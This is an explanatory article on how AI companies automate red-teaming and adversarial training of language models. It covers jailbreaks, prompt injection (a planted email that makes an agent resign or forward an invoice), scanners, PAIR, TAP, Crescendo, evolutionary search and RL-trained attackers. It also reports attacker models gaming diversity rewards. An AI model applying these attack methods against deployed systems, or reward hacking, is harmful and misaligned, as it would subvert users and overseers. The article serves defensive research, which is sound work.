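# Automated Red-Teaming and Automated Reinforcement in AI Companies

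## What are automated red-teaming and automated reinforcement?

Red-teaming is attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find failures before others do. In automated red-teaming, software or an AI model writes, runs and refines the attacks. AI companies use it on their own large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find inputs that make a model leak private data or give dangerous advice. They then train the model on what they found. This training is automated reinforcement when its rewards or preferences come from programs or other models rather than from human raters.

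"Automated red-teaming" is an established term. OpenAI's post *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the aim of automated red-teaming as generating large numbers of examples in which an AI behaves incorrectly. "Automated reinforcement" is a descriptive label with no settled technical meaning. Strictly, it means reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring its behaviour) in which a machine does the scoring. Loosely, it also covers training a model on examples that another model wrote.

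### From war games to language models

The "red" in red-teaming comes from military games, though accounts differ on which ones. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the US military, which assigned some of its own people to play the enemy in exercises. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence the colour. In both accounts, someone on the planners' own side played the opponent and tried to win.

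Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" to test their systems in much the same way. Security people also distinguished red-teaming from penetration testing. As *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) explains, penetration testing means hiring experts to look for holes in a computer system, whereas red-teaming involves modelling an adversary and mapping the weak points from the adversary's side. On this view, even a clever attack has little value if no real opponent could carry it out.

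The meaning shifted again with language models. A red-teamer can talk to the model, without having to break in, and try to provoke hateful, false or dangerous output before an ordinary user does. At first, people did nearly all of this by hand. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022, and more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, over 2,000 volunteers prompted the largest models to produce harmful content.

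Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming has lost something. It began as a way to critique a whole plan, including whether to build the thing at all, but AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in a finished model. That description seems accurate, and automation probably narrows the practice further, because a program can attack a model far more easily than it can question a business decision. Gillespie and colleagues add that the boundaries of red-teaming remain unclear, which is one reason to ask what a company did when it says it "red-teamed" a product.

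### Agents, post-training and reinforcement learning

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. An AI agent is a system built around such a model that can also act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools and interacts with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. It might create files or take actions on the web. The model receives whatever a tool returns as more text. If a user asks an agent to find a train, the model reads the user's request and the words on the timetable page as one sequence of text.

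Developers make these models in stages. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, a model learns patterns from enormous amounts of data. Developers then refine the model's abilities and behaviour in post-training, mainly by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual form, they show the model examples of good responses and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make similar responses more likely.

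Reinforcement learning needs no finished examples. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model produces responses to a prompt, each response gets a number as its reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. In the simplest setting, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the update is the same as in ordinary training on text, except that the model generated the text and each response counts in proportion to its reward.

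Written out, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is

$$U(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\,r(x,y)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and responses. The last term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the version from before reinforcement learning. A larger constant $c$ makes this penalty count more relative to the reward. The penalty is included because a model trained on reward alone may start to produce garbled language or engage in reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in how it is given without doing what the developer intended.

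When only full success is rewarded, reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model already does occasionally. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce an exact film quotation and rewarded them only when the whole quotation appeared. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so after some 40 training steps without progress, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. Size does not explain the whole difference, because models that the researchers had first trained not to produce the quotation also failed. They never produced it, so there was nothing to reward. In safety training, if a model falls for a certain attack every time, there is no safe response to reward, and if an attack-writing model never succeeds, there is no successful attack to reward. Partial credit for near misses can get around this.

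In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), training makes safer outputs more likely if the raters consistently favour harmless answers. Automated reinforcement replaces the human raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two ways to do this. A capable language model can state the preferences instead, or the reward can come from an external check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Open-ended tasks have no such check, so developers may write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have a model score a response on each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the scorer.

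People still choose what deserves a high score, while the machine does the scoring, thousands of times a day if needed. Where AI feedback follows a "constitution", a written set of principles for the model's behaviour, humans wrote those principles.

In its looser sense, automated reinforcement includes training without a reward. A model writes, say, ten thousand attacks with the correct response to each, and the developer fine-tunes another model on the pairs. This is not strictly reinforcement, but it serves the same purpose and needs no human rater. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-Red* that developers use both methods in safety training. Their paper describes an attacker, also called GPT-Red, that OpenAI trained against models that were learning to resist it.

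### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Most of the relevant attacks are either prompt injections or jailbreaks, which people often confuse. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who did much to popularise the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden. Suppose a company trained its model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. The model refuses when a user asks for the ending directly. If the user then asks for a short play in which two librarians argue about who committed the murder, the model writes it and names the murderer. Real jailbreaks use similar indirection to get material on weapons or self-harm.

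Prompt injection is text that makes a model obey instructions it should not trust. It is direct if the user sends it. For example, a cooking website runs an assistant on someone else's model and instructs it to discuss only recipes. A visitor types that those instructions no longer apply and asks for football results, and the assistant provides them. This is a failure because the user's message overrode the website's instructions, even though football results are harmless and the model's maker never forbade them.

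In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text sits in a web page, email, file or tool result. A page about tulips might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to answer in French, so an English-speaking user who asks for a summary gets one in French. The example is close to one in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which observes that jailbreaks are meant to elicit severely unsafe content, while indirect injections can be meant to elicit any behaviour the user did not want. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim and may never see the injected text.

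In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and showed that it worked on real products. They found that Microsoft's Bing Chat could pick up instructions from a page open in the browser, even when the text was invisible to the user. They argued that letting a model retrieve outside material blurs the line between data and instructions.

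Developers have tried to redraw that line with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages highest, followed by text from the application's developer, the user, and tool results, in that order. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking source. But the model follows this ranking only as well as it has learned to in training, and a sufficiently good attack can get past it.

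### One failure, from discovery to retest

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, describes an attack that OpenAI's own automated attacker found. A planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. An invented case of the same kind shows how a company can use such a failure to change a model.

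An AI company tests its email assistant with a made-up user, Maria, and a made-up mailbox. Maria asks the assistant to summarise her unread messages, one of which is a newsletter about garden furniture. Near the bottom of the newsletter, an attacker, here a language model, has written an instruction for any assistant reading it to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The assistant writes a decent summary and forwards the invoice.

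A judge, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the attack succeeded. In this case, a short program can check whether any message went to the outside address. One did, so the program records a failure, along with the newsletter and everything the assistant did.

A model trained on only one recorded failure might learn the wrong lesson, such as ignoring newsletters or avoiding invoices, so the attacker generates variants of the attack. It moves the instruction into a calendar invitation, disguises it as a notice from the IT department, or changes it to tell the assistant to delete a message instead of forwarding one. The company runs the variants against the assistant, and many of them work.

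Retraining the assistant on attacks like these is called adversarial training. The assistant works repeatedly through the mailboxes that contain hidden instructions. A run earns a reward of 1 if the hidden instruction had no effect and Maria got her summary, and 0 otherwise. Without the summary requirement, an assistant that refused to open any mail would score perfectly. If the assistant at first resists a particular variant in four runs out of ten, each update makes what it did in those four runs a little more likely, and after enough updates it resists nearly every time.

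That result is limited evidence of how the assistant will handle new attacks, so the company tests it on mailboxes kept out of training. These have new senders, new wordings and new attack goals, such as moving a meeting. Some contain no attack. In one, Maria herself asks the assistant to forward an invoice to her accountant, and refusing also counts as a failure, called over-refusal. The company uses any attack that still works to start another round.

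### Why companies automated

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says that the time needed to design and run human red-teaming exercises limits how quickly the company can identify new kinds of failure and build safeguards against them. OpenAI was presenting an automated attacker, so it had an interest in stressing the limits of human testing. But *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at the bank Capital One, reaches a similar view. It says that human work is expensive, which limits the number and variety of test cases, and that attacks from crowdworkers tend to follow templates. The work can also harm the testers psychologically. Gillespie and colleagues compare it to content moderation on social media, whose psychological toll was overlooked for too long.

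Agents made the shortage worse. Early chatbots mostly read what their users typed, but a browser agent may also read emails, attachments, shared documents, forum posts and any web page it opens. Attacks can therefore come from a range of places that OpenAI calls effectively unbounded. The agent can also do more damage, by sending money or deleting files. If there were twenty places to hide an instruction, fifty tasks a user might set and thirty things an attacker might want, there would be 30,000 combinations, even before varying the wording of the attacks.

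The most important reason is probably the need for training data. One working attack shows that a vulnerability exists, which may be enough for a test, but training requires far more examples. Sets of attacks from human red-teamers or real incidents are limited in size, and Wallace and colleagues report that models trained on them quickly overfit, learning to resist the particular patterns in the set but staying vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. OpenAI also says that its human red-teaming exercises produce valuable examples but not the volume or diversity that training requires.

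Generating many attacks automatically was easier than making them both varied and effective. In 2024 OpenAI acknowledged that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that did not work. Training a model on many rewordings of one attack would overfit it, much as training on a small human-written set would, so the company's researchers began to reward their attacker for differing from its earlier attempts as well as for succeeding.

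## How does software search for a model's failures?

Software can search for failures without a specially trained attacker. The simplest programs send the target a fixed list of prompts and check the replies, while more elaborate ones use the replies to choose what to try next. For the model in the earlier example, which must never reveal the ending of a detective novel, a fixed list might contain two hundred ways of asking for the ending that have worked on other models. An adaptive program might start with one of these prompts, get a refusal that mentions the butler, and ask about the butler next.

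Most of these methods need only black-box access, which means sending text to the model and reading its answer, as any customer can. Gradient-based search is the main exception because it uses the model's parameters.

### Scanners

A scanner is a program that runs a library of known attacks against a model. One of the best known is garak, which the computer scientist Leon Derczynski started in 2023 and the chipmaker NVIDIA now maintains. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare it to Nmap, which finds the computers on a network by sending out packets of data and analysing the replies. A garak "probe" sends prompts meant to provoke one kind of failure, such as repeating training data or recommending software packages that don't exist. A "detector" then checks each reply for that failure. Optional "buffs" alter the prompts before they reach the model, for example by paraphrasing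 or translating them.

The project page for NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes and a default of five replies per prompt. Repetition matters because a model's answers vary. If a prompt triggers a failure one time in ten, a single try misses it 90% of the time, and five tries miss it 59% of the time. Microsoft's red team notes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that testing at scale also helps estimate how likely a failure is.

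Scanning takes little work because nobody has to write the thousands of prompts a probe may send, and the simplest probes need no second model. But a fixed list of prompts mostly finds failures already found elsewhere. Derczynski and colleagues warn that a set plan is brittle and covers little of what a user could type, so garak also includes some probes that adapt to the replies. Garak's simplest detectors look for telltale phrases, so each recognises only one known problem. Developers can also train their models on the published prompts. Because of these limits, a bad result from a scanner is more informative than a good one.

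With Microsoft's PyRIT, the user builds a test by choosing a goal, a starting prompt, "converters" that change the prompt's form, and a way to score the reply. Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes three ways to use the tool: a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a programming framework. In *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, Microsoft blogger vsriramdas (2026) counted more than 50 sets of test prompts, more than 70 converters and six attack strategies.

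Converters can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Microsoft's documentation for its *AI Red Teaming Agent*, a hosted service that uses PyRIT, gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to loot a bank but may answer when the characters of the question are reversed. The likely reason is that most safety training uses ordinary English in ordinary formatting (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, 2026), so the same harmful request in an unusual form may fall outside what the model learned to refuse.

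The hosted service's tests for leaked data and prohibited actions are limited to a single message, in English, with synthetic data. Microsoft recommends that people review the results because some will be false positives.

Scanners can also miss attacks that worked. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT and two other scanners against four models and labelled more than a thousand replies by hand. In the worst case, garak's detectors misjudged 37% of the successful attacks. PyRIT, which used a language model as its judge, made the fewest errors. garak's attacks appeared the most effective, but that ranking is uncertain because each scanner measured its own success rate. The tools have changed a lot since 2024.

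### Searching with gradients

During training, a gradient indicates how to change each of a model's parameters to make a desired output more likely. An attacker with access to the parameters can turn this around by keeping the parameters fixed and changing the text. The aim is to find

$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s}\ \log p_\theta(y\mid x,s)$$

Here $x$ is the forbidden request, $s$ is a string added after it, and $y$ is the beginning of an answer that complies, such as "The murderer is". The search looks for the string $s^{*}$ that makes this beginning most probable. The aim is for the model to then finish the sentence.

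The program starts with an arbitrary string. It uses the gradient to estimate which tokens to swap, tests the promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. It can't try every string, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ strings of 20 tokens. The resulting string often looks like gibberish.

Research in 2023 showed that such strings could make safety-trained models produce harmful answers, and that a string found on one model could work on others. It is less clear how well they transfer. Derczynski and colleagues called these attacks highly transferable in 2024, but Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they have difficulty transferring to new models or settings. Both may be right, since models changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026.

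When a company attacks its own model, transfer hardly matters and access is no obstacle, but the company still has to pay for many queries. I think the kind of failure the search finds is a bigger drawback for most companies.

A string of gibberish can show that a model is breakable, but it reveals little about whether a well-written email could also break it. Wallace and colleagues regard searches for such strings as a complement to attackers that write ordinary language.

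### Models that rewrite failed attacks

An ordinary language model can also act as the attacker if someone gives it suitable instructions. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a method from 2023, works as follows:

1. The attacker model receives a goal, such as learning who committed the murder, and writes a prompt.
2. The target answers.
3. A judge scores the answer.
4. The attacker reads its own prompt, the answer and the score, then writes a better prompt.

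The loop ends when an attack works or the budget runs out. The attacker's parameters never change, so all the information it gathers about the target is in its context.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) develops several versions of a prompt at once. The attacker model might rewrite one failed prompt as a stage play, an exam question and an obituary, then the program drops the versions that have strayed from the goal or scored badly when tried on the victim model. The attacker writes new variations of the rest. This guards against using every attempt on one bad idea, but requires far more computation than developing a single version.

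In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared PAIR and TAP on 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, both succeeded on 60% of the requests, but PAIR used 26 model calls per request and TAP used 762. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 66% and PAIR on 53%. Neither exceeded 5% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three targets date from 2024, so the figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging current models.

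Crescendo spreads an attack over several messages in a conversation. It might first ask a harmless question about the novel's characters, then ask about their alibis, and then ask which alibi is shown to be false in the last chapter. Each request goes slightly further than the previous answer, exploiting the model's tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far. A scanner that sends only single messages would miss this kind of failure.

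Prompted attackers need only black-box access, and they produce attacks that a person can read and learn from. Their range is limited to the kinds of attack the attacker model proposes, and a model with safety training may refuse to write them.

### Refining an attack or starting afresh

PAIR makes its queries in sequence, with each attack building on the last. The alternative is best-of-N sampling, in which the attacker writes $N$ separate attacks from scratch and keeps any that works. If each has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

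$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Feedback from failed attempts can matter more as the number of attempts grows. In an invented example, an attacker has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, so its chance of at least one success is 10% after five attempts and 33% after twenty. If the attacker instead learns enough from each failure to raise its chance on the next attempt by one percentage point, those figures rise to 19% and 92%.

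Wallace and colleagues tested this with a model from the GPT-5 series as the target. The attacker was a "helpful-only" model, without the usual training to refuse, rather than GPT-Red, and its parameters stayed frozen. In each scenario, a high-priority message gave the target an instruction, and the attacker filled an empty slot in a lower-priority message to try to make the target break that instruction. A scenario counted as a success if at least one attack worked.

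Both approaches improved with more queries, but the attacker that worked in sequence succeeded in more scenarios for the same number of queries. Its advantage was clearest when that number was large.

The researchers' tool could show the attacker everything the target did, comments from judge models, and the probabilities of the target's tokens. Those probabilities can reveal a near miss. If a change of wording raises the chance of the forbidden answer from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, the target will still almost always refuse, but the attacker can use the increase to guide its next attempt. An attacker that starts afresh each time loses this information and may repeat the same failed idea.

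The attacker could also save an attack in a file, edit part of it, or write code to produce variants, so some of the advantage may come from these tools rather than the feedback. A count of queries also leaves out the extra time needed to work in sequence, since each query must wait for the one before it, while independent attempts can all run at once.

### Evolution with an archive

An attacker that keeps refining its best attack can end up with many versions of the same attack. Evolutionary search starts with a population of attacks, makes altered copies and keeps the better ones. Rainbow Teaming, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere introduced in 2024, added an archive that forces the population to stay varied.

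The archive is a grid. For the detective novel, the rows might be the secrets to extract (the murderer, the motive, the weapon) and the columns the styles of attack (role play, misspelling, an appeal to authority). Each cell holds the best attack of its kind so far. The program picks an attack from the grid, has a language model rewrite it to fit another cell, and tries the result on the target. A judge compares the new attack with the one already in that cell, and the program keeps the better one. Attacks in different cells never compete, so a strong role play about the murderer can't replace a mediocre appeal to authority about the weapon.

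This search needs only black-box access, but filling the archive takes many model calls, which Zhou and colleagues put at about 6,000 initially, plus four per test case. In their comparison, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 18% of requests against Llama 3.1 70B and none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is a poor result, but the comparison measured success on given requests, while the archive is meant to find many different kinds of failure. The grid also limits the search, because people usually choose the rows and columns, and nothing directs the search toward failures that fit none of them.

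In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) required their search to produce sufficiently different prompts and find failures across six categories, including data theft and misuse of tools. The search found 47 confirmed failures in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, while fixed templates found 18 with the same query budget. Without the diversity requirement, the search fell back on repeating templates. The team tested its own method on one model, but the result fits the reasoning behind Rainbow Teaming.

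### Agents that choose the methods

By 2025 there were dozens of attack methods, and choosing among them had become a separate task. Some researchers gave that task to AI agents.

AutoRedTeamer, built by Zhou and colleagues, uses two agents. One expands the library of attacks. It searches for recent research papers on jailbreaking, scores them for novelty and likely effectiveness, and writes code for the promising methods. It then tries each new attack on a small set of requests and reworks any that succeed less than 30% of the time. The other agent runs the tests. For each request, it chooses attacks from the library and can apply several in turn, using a record of which combinations worked on similar requests. A judge model checks whether the target gave a harmful answer, and a separate check catches prompts that have drifted from the original subject.

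AutoRedTeamer started with four attacks designed by people and added eight. It succeeded on 82% of requests against Llama 3.1 70B, using 14 model calls per request after an initial 82 calls to build its attack library. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded on 28%, while no other adaptive method in the comparison exceeded 5%. A fixed prompt by Pliny, a well-known human jailbreaker, succeeded on 14% against the same model. Against GPT-4o, AutoRedTeamer reached 69%, behind the 76% of AutoDAN-Turbo, which discovers its own prompting strategies but needs much more computation up front.

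Much of the gain seems to come from choosing and combining attacks. Pliny's prompt, one of the four original attacks, reached 63% against Llama 3.1 70B when used alone. AutoRedTeamer reached 75% with all four and 82% with the eight additional attacks. Zhou and colleagues caution that the system may overfit to a particular model's weaknesses, and that the biases of its component models limit what it can find.

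The security company Dreadnode built a red-teaming agent. The operator describes in plain language what to test, and the agent picks the attacks, writes and runs the code, and reports the results. It can use more than 45 attack methods and 450 transforms, which do the same job as PyRIT's converters.

In their case study, Dheekonda and colleagues used the agent to attack Meta's Llama Scout, with 68 goals involving harmful or biased content. The agent used TAP, Crescendo and a relative of TAP called Graph of Attacks with Pruning, each with several transforms. In about three hours it ran 674 attacks, comprising 7,727 trials, and the team reported a success rate of 85%. TAP took an average of 25.4 trials per goal, compared with 9.4 for Crescendo and 8.6 for the graph method. Attacks without any transform succeeded 80% of the time, so the model was fairly easy to attack even without them.

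The 85% success rate also looks too high. It matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, but the same results list only 401 full jailbreaks and 20 partial ones, along with 253 refusals. The findings outnumber the full and partial jailbreaks by 152, which is exactly the number of findings that the system rated as low severity. Apparently some refusals were counted as successes. Full jailbreaks alone make up 59.5% of the attacks.

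Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that the three hours covered a limited set of attacks and goals, and that a full assessment would take days. They also did not test whether the agent chooses attacks as well as an expert would. The same model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both wrote and judged the attacks, so any blind spot it had could affect both steps. Help Net Security's report on the study, *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, adds that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, and that success against it indicates little about the strongest current models.

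Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent itself sometimes refuses to work because its underlying model treats the operator's request as harmful. The team chose Kimi for this reason. Heavily safety-trained models refuse most often on subjects such as self-harm and biological or chemical weapons, which are among those developers most need to test.

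## How is an attacker model trained?

The attackers in the previous section were mostly ordinary language models with suitable instructions, and whatever they found out about a target was lost when the run ended. Training an attacker with reinforcement learning keeps what it learns in its parameters. The attacker writes a batch of attacks, the target responds, and a training program rewards the attacks that made the target fail, adjusting the attacker's parameters to make those attacks more likely next time.

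### A reward for another model's failure

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, an influential early paper from DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of Gopher wrote opening questions, and the chatbot answered them. The team fine-tuned a smaller model to recognise offensive language and used it to estimate the probability that each answer was offensive.

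Before training the attacker, the researchers prompted it to list questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on those questions, then trained the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the objective of this kind of training as

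$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid z)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the attacker. It receives an instruction $z$ and writes an attack $x$, and the target replies with $y$. The reward $R(y)$ is a score for how harmful the reply is. As in the general formula in the first section, the second term penalizes drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. Unlike in that formula, the reward depends on the output of a second model, the target, which does not change.

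Besides preventing garbled text, the penalty is supposed to keep the attacker from settling on a single attack, a failure called mode collapse. Perez and colleagues found that how well this worked depended on the penalty's strength. With the weakest penalty they tried, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as a set written by paid human adversaries.

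### Why the attacker repeats itself

Mode collapse follows from the objective. If only the reward counted, the best policy would be to send the single most successful attack every time. With the penalty, the policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^{*}(x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $R(x)$ is the average reward that attack $x$ earns. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two attacks, one of which works 90% of the time and the other 80%. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the trained attacker prefers the better one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to one, although the other is nearly as good. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the preference shrinks to 2.7 to one. Raising $\beta$ further has a cost. At $\beta=1$, the 90% attack gains a factor of only 2.5 over a prompt that never works, so an attacker that started out writing mostly useless prompts still does.

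Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and it can collapse well before then. Hong and colleagues explain that once an attacker has found a few attacks that work, training makes them more common. Those attacks then earn most of the reward in the next batch and become more common still. The objective doesn't reward the attacker for trying new attacks.

A thousand questions about invisibility reveal only one weakness, so Hong and colleagues added rewards for novelty. Their program compared each new attack with all the earlier ones, both in wording and in meaning. To compare meanings, it used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. An attack received a higher reward the less it resembled earlier ones, which pushed the attacker to keep trying new ones. A further bonus encouraged randomness in general. In tests with a small attacker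 based on GPT-2, this method produced more varied attacks than plain reinforcement learning, and they provoked at least as many toxic replies.

### Giving the attacker different goals

Alex Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separated choosing an attack's goal from making the attack work. A language model that hasn't been trained to attack can come up with varied attacks, but they often fail. So they had such a model write a long list of goals, and used reinforcement learning only to make the attacks on those goals succeed.

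Each goal came with its own test. For example, if the goal of a prompt injection was to make the target persuade the user to exercise daily, the test was to ask another language model whether the target's reply urged daily exercise. The reward was the probability that this model assigned to "yes", which OpenAI calls a rule-based reward. For jailbreaks, the team turned an existing set of human-written attempts into goals and tests, and averaged the rule-based reward with a score from OpenAI's general moderation model.

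This still left attackers that used one trick for every goal, such as asking for a satirical newspaper column each time. So the team had the attacker write five attacks in a row on the same goal, with the earlier ones in view, and rewarded it for making each one different. The diversity reward for attack number $T$ was

$$R_{\mathrm{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

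where $p_t$ is an earlier attack, $p_T$ is the new one and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity. $\phi_{\mathrm{style}}$ is an embedding with the part that reflects the goal subtracted, which leaves roughly the style. Two satirical columns, one about stealing cars and one about laundering money, would therefore count as much the same.

The full reward multiplied this term by the success reward, a reward for staying close to an example attack, and a penalty for length. Multiplying the terms prevents a high score on one from making up for a very low score on another. The length penalty was necessary because attackers had learned to make their attacks look more diverse by adding arbitrary text.

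The team trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The jailbreak results show the trade-off between how varied the attacks are and how often they succeed. Higher numbers in the middle columns mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Variety overall | Variety of style | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
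| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals and rewards | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, with several attacks in a row | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, rewarding variety of style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

These figures are averages over three training runs per method, and the runs differed a lot, especially with the novelty rewards. The last column counts any reply that the moderation model flagged, even if it didn't meet the attack's particular goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked for that goal, success fell to 15% for the single-attack version and 3% for the versions with several attacks. The attackers had mostly learned to provoke unsafe replies regardless of the goal they were given.

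The case for separate goals is stronger for prompt injection, because no general score can measure whether an injection succeeded. Urging exercise, for example, is good advice in some conversations and a failure in others. The only reward for success therefore came from each goal's own test, which the trained attackers passed in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker.

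### Gaming the diversity reward

Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks from models trained with the novelty rewards scored as fairly diverse but looked much alike to a person. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta and the University of Maryland, examined this problem directly. They trained a prompt-injection attacker called RL-Hammer. Without a reward for diversity, it settled on one pattern per training run, typically a fixed opening and a fixed ending around the goal. The template could then have been used without the attacker. Training again from a different random start often gave a different template.

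The team then added several kinds of diversity reward, which worked on the measured results. The attacks' similarity, as rated by a language model, fell from 0.96 without a diversity reward to 0.01 with one based on embeddings. The success rate stayed at 97% or higher with every diversity reward.

The attacks were less varied than their scores indicated. When rewarded for different wording, the attacker changed capital letters and reordered phrases. With the embedding reward, it put an irrelevant question, such as why people in ancient civilisations wore socks to bed, in front of an attack it had already used. The question changed the embedding, so the attack counted as new. This is reward hacking, and the similarity-rating model also rated these attacks as different, even though the attacker had not trained against that model in this run.

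Any diversity reward of this kind measures the text, but a developer cares whether two attacks exploit different weaknesses. A direct test is to repair the weaknesses that a first round of attacks revealed and see whether the attacker still succeeds. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with their own jailbreak attacker in *Auto-RT*. Its hundred best strategies succeeded 56% of the time on average against the open model Vicuna 7B. After the team added defences based on those strategies, a second round still succeeded 47% of the time. The success rate fell from 32% to 20% for an attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning, and from 30% to 6% for one prompted with a few examples. This test gives better evidence of variety than an embedding score, but every measurement requires a round of defence.

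### When almost every attack fails

Mode collapse happens to attackers that succeed. Against a well-defended target, an attacker may never get that far.

RL-Hammer's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes the difficulty easy to see. The attacker writes a group of eight attacks on the same goal. Each earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the target carries out the injected instruction correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The program then scores each attack against its own group:

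$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If one attack in eight works, it gets a large positive score and the others get small negative ones, so the attacker becomes more likely to produce similar attacks. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the scores don't show which attempts came closest to working. Wen and colleagues found that GRPO on its own succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model without special defences, but almost never against well-defended models. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes the same obstacle for another injection attacker, since most randomly generated attacks fail outright.

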